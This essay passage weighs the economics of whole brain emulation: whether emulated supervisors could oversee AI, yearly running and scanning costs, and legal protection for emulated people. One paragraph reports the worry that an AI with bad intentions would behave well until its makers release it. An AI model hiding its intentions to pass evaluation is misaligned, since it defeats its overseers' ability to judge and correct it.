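*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that emulations would run at one to five times human speed, which would remove most of the advantage Tomasik describes. Running one for a year would cost as much as employing about 875 senior professionals at $200 an hour. A large AI company could still afford a few emulated supervisors, so for a team that small, the objections about fidelity and trust matter more than cost.

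The essay warns that a copied supervisor might be "effectively drunk or insane", because small errors in plasticity could change how an emulation thinks. Even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy, because nobody has ever lived as software among copies of themselves. Candidates would also have to be suitable for the job and willing to have their brains destroyed, though someone already dying might agree more readily. If every supervisor were a copy of the same person, they would all tend to miss the same things.

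The essay also argues, less convincingly, that people may have better reason to trust AI than an emulation, since researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model and will have tested it far more thoroughly. As Tomasik points out, an AI with bad intentions would have a reason to behave well until its makers released it. A person's record includes decades of conduct from before anyone thought of copying them. But a living supervisor has the same kind of record and can use AI tools to keep up. An organisation that distrusts its AI could hire hundreds of such people for the price of one emulation.

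Another proposal is to study an emulation as a working example of human values. This would need only a few emulations, which would not have to compete with AI on price. However, researchers can already interview living people and run experiments with them, and language models have learned much about human values from human writing. Safety was also Schons's original reason for studying emulation, but he is now less certain it would help, given how fast AI is developing.

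### What a year of emulated life would cost

At $40,000 an hour, running an emulation for all 8,760 hours of a year costs $350 million. At five times human speed, the customer would get five years of experience for that, at $70 million each. England's health service has for many years generally paid for treatments that cost up to about £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life, which is about $40,000, the same as one hour of running the emulation.

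The table shows how far the price would have to fall to fit various yearly budgets. The price halves every 17 months on the faster of the two memory trends and every 2.2 years on the slower one.

| Yearly budget | Roughly comparable to | Fall needed | Years, faster trend | Years, slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Running a very large yacht | 14-fold | 6 | 8 |
| $100,000 | Kidney dialysis in the United States | 3,500-fold | 17 | 26 |
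| $10,000 | Owning a new car | 35,000-fold | 22 | 33 |
| $1,000 | An ordinary hobby | 350,000-fold | 27 | 41 |

These periods assume that someone already knows how to build an emulation, and that demand from AI companies doesn't keep chip rents high.

Falling prices would also make a long emulated life cheaper than the first year's bill suggests. If running an emulation costs *C* a year at the start and the price halves every *H* years, the cost of running it for ever is

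total = *C* × *H* / ln 2

With *C* at $350 million, this comes to about $730 million on the faster trend and $1.1 billion on the slower one. There are about 3,000 billionaires in the world. Prices can't keep halving forever, but after a few decades a modest investment fund could cover the remaining cost.

The scan may be a bigger obstacle. An employer can spread the cost of one scan over a million copies, but everyone who wants to survive needs a scan of their own. If the scanning equipment, which the cost essay puts at $4 billion, lasted four years and scanned one brain a year, each customer's share would be $1 billion. According to the same essay, each of the brain's 1.2 million cubes of tissue also needs 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling, or 1.8 to 3 million hours in all. At $50 an hour, that would cost $90 million to $150 million. Robots might reduce this labor cost, but cheaper chips would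 not.

Unlike employers, customers who want emulation in order to survive can wait for it. Keeping a preserved brain in cold storage costs far less than scanning or emulating it. If the preservation is good enough, a customer could die decades before emulation becomes affordable and still be emulated, so this market could appear long after AI has taken all the jobs.

### Is "hobby" the right word?

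Paying to survive as an emulation would be household spending, as hobbies are, so in that sense "hobby" fits. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, considers digital immortality "small potatoes" compared with the other effects digital people could have, including on productivity. If AI does the productive work instead, digital immortality may be most of the value that emulations still offer.

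Household spending on emulation need not be a hobby, any more than spending on dialysis is. An emulated person whose body has died depends on hardware as a patient with kidney failure depends on a dialysis machine, and would probably give up almost anything else before missing a payment. "Hobby" better describes a collector who runs scans of historical figures, or someone still alive who makes a copy of themselves to talk to. There may be such people, but people who expect to die unless they are emulated would pay far more, and would probably provide most of the money.

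"Hobby" is an even less suitable word for the person being emulated. Rosenthal describes how Rhizome, an arts organisation that puts old software online, saves money by ending a session after three minutes without activity. That is harmless for a game, but an emulated person would have good reason to fear an owner who lost interest.

Belkin finds some comfort in the poor economics of emulation, because nobody will force uploads to work if their labour is inefficient. But a private owner might mistreat them for other reasons. *Digital minds must be protected from torture* points out that private citizens own a lot of computers and are largely free to run what they like on them, and that some future programs may matter morally. An owner who ran a person for amusement would not care whether AI could do the same work for less. If emulations became a hobby, they would need at least as much legal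 protection as emulated workers.
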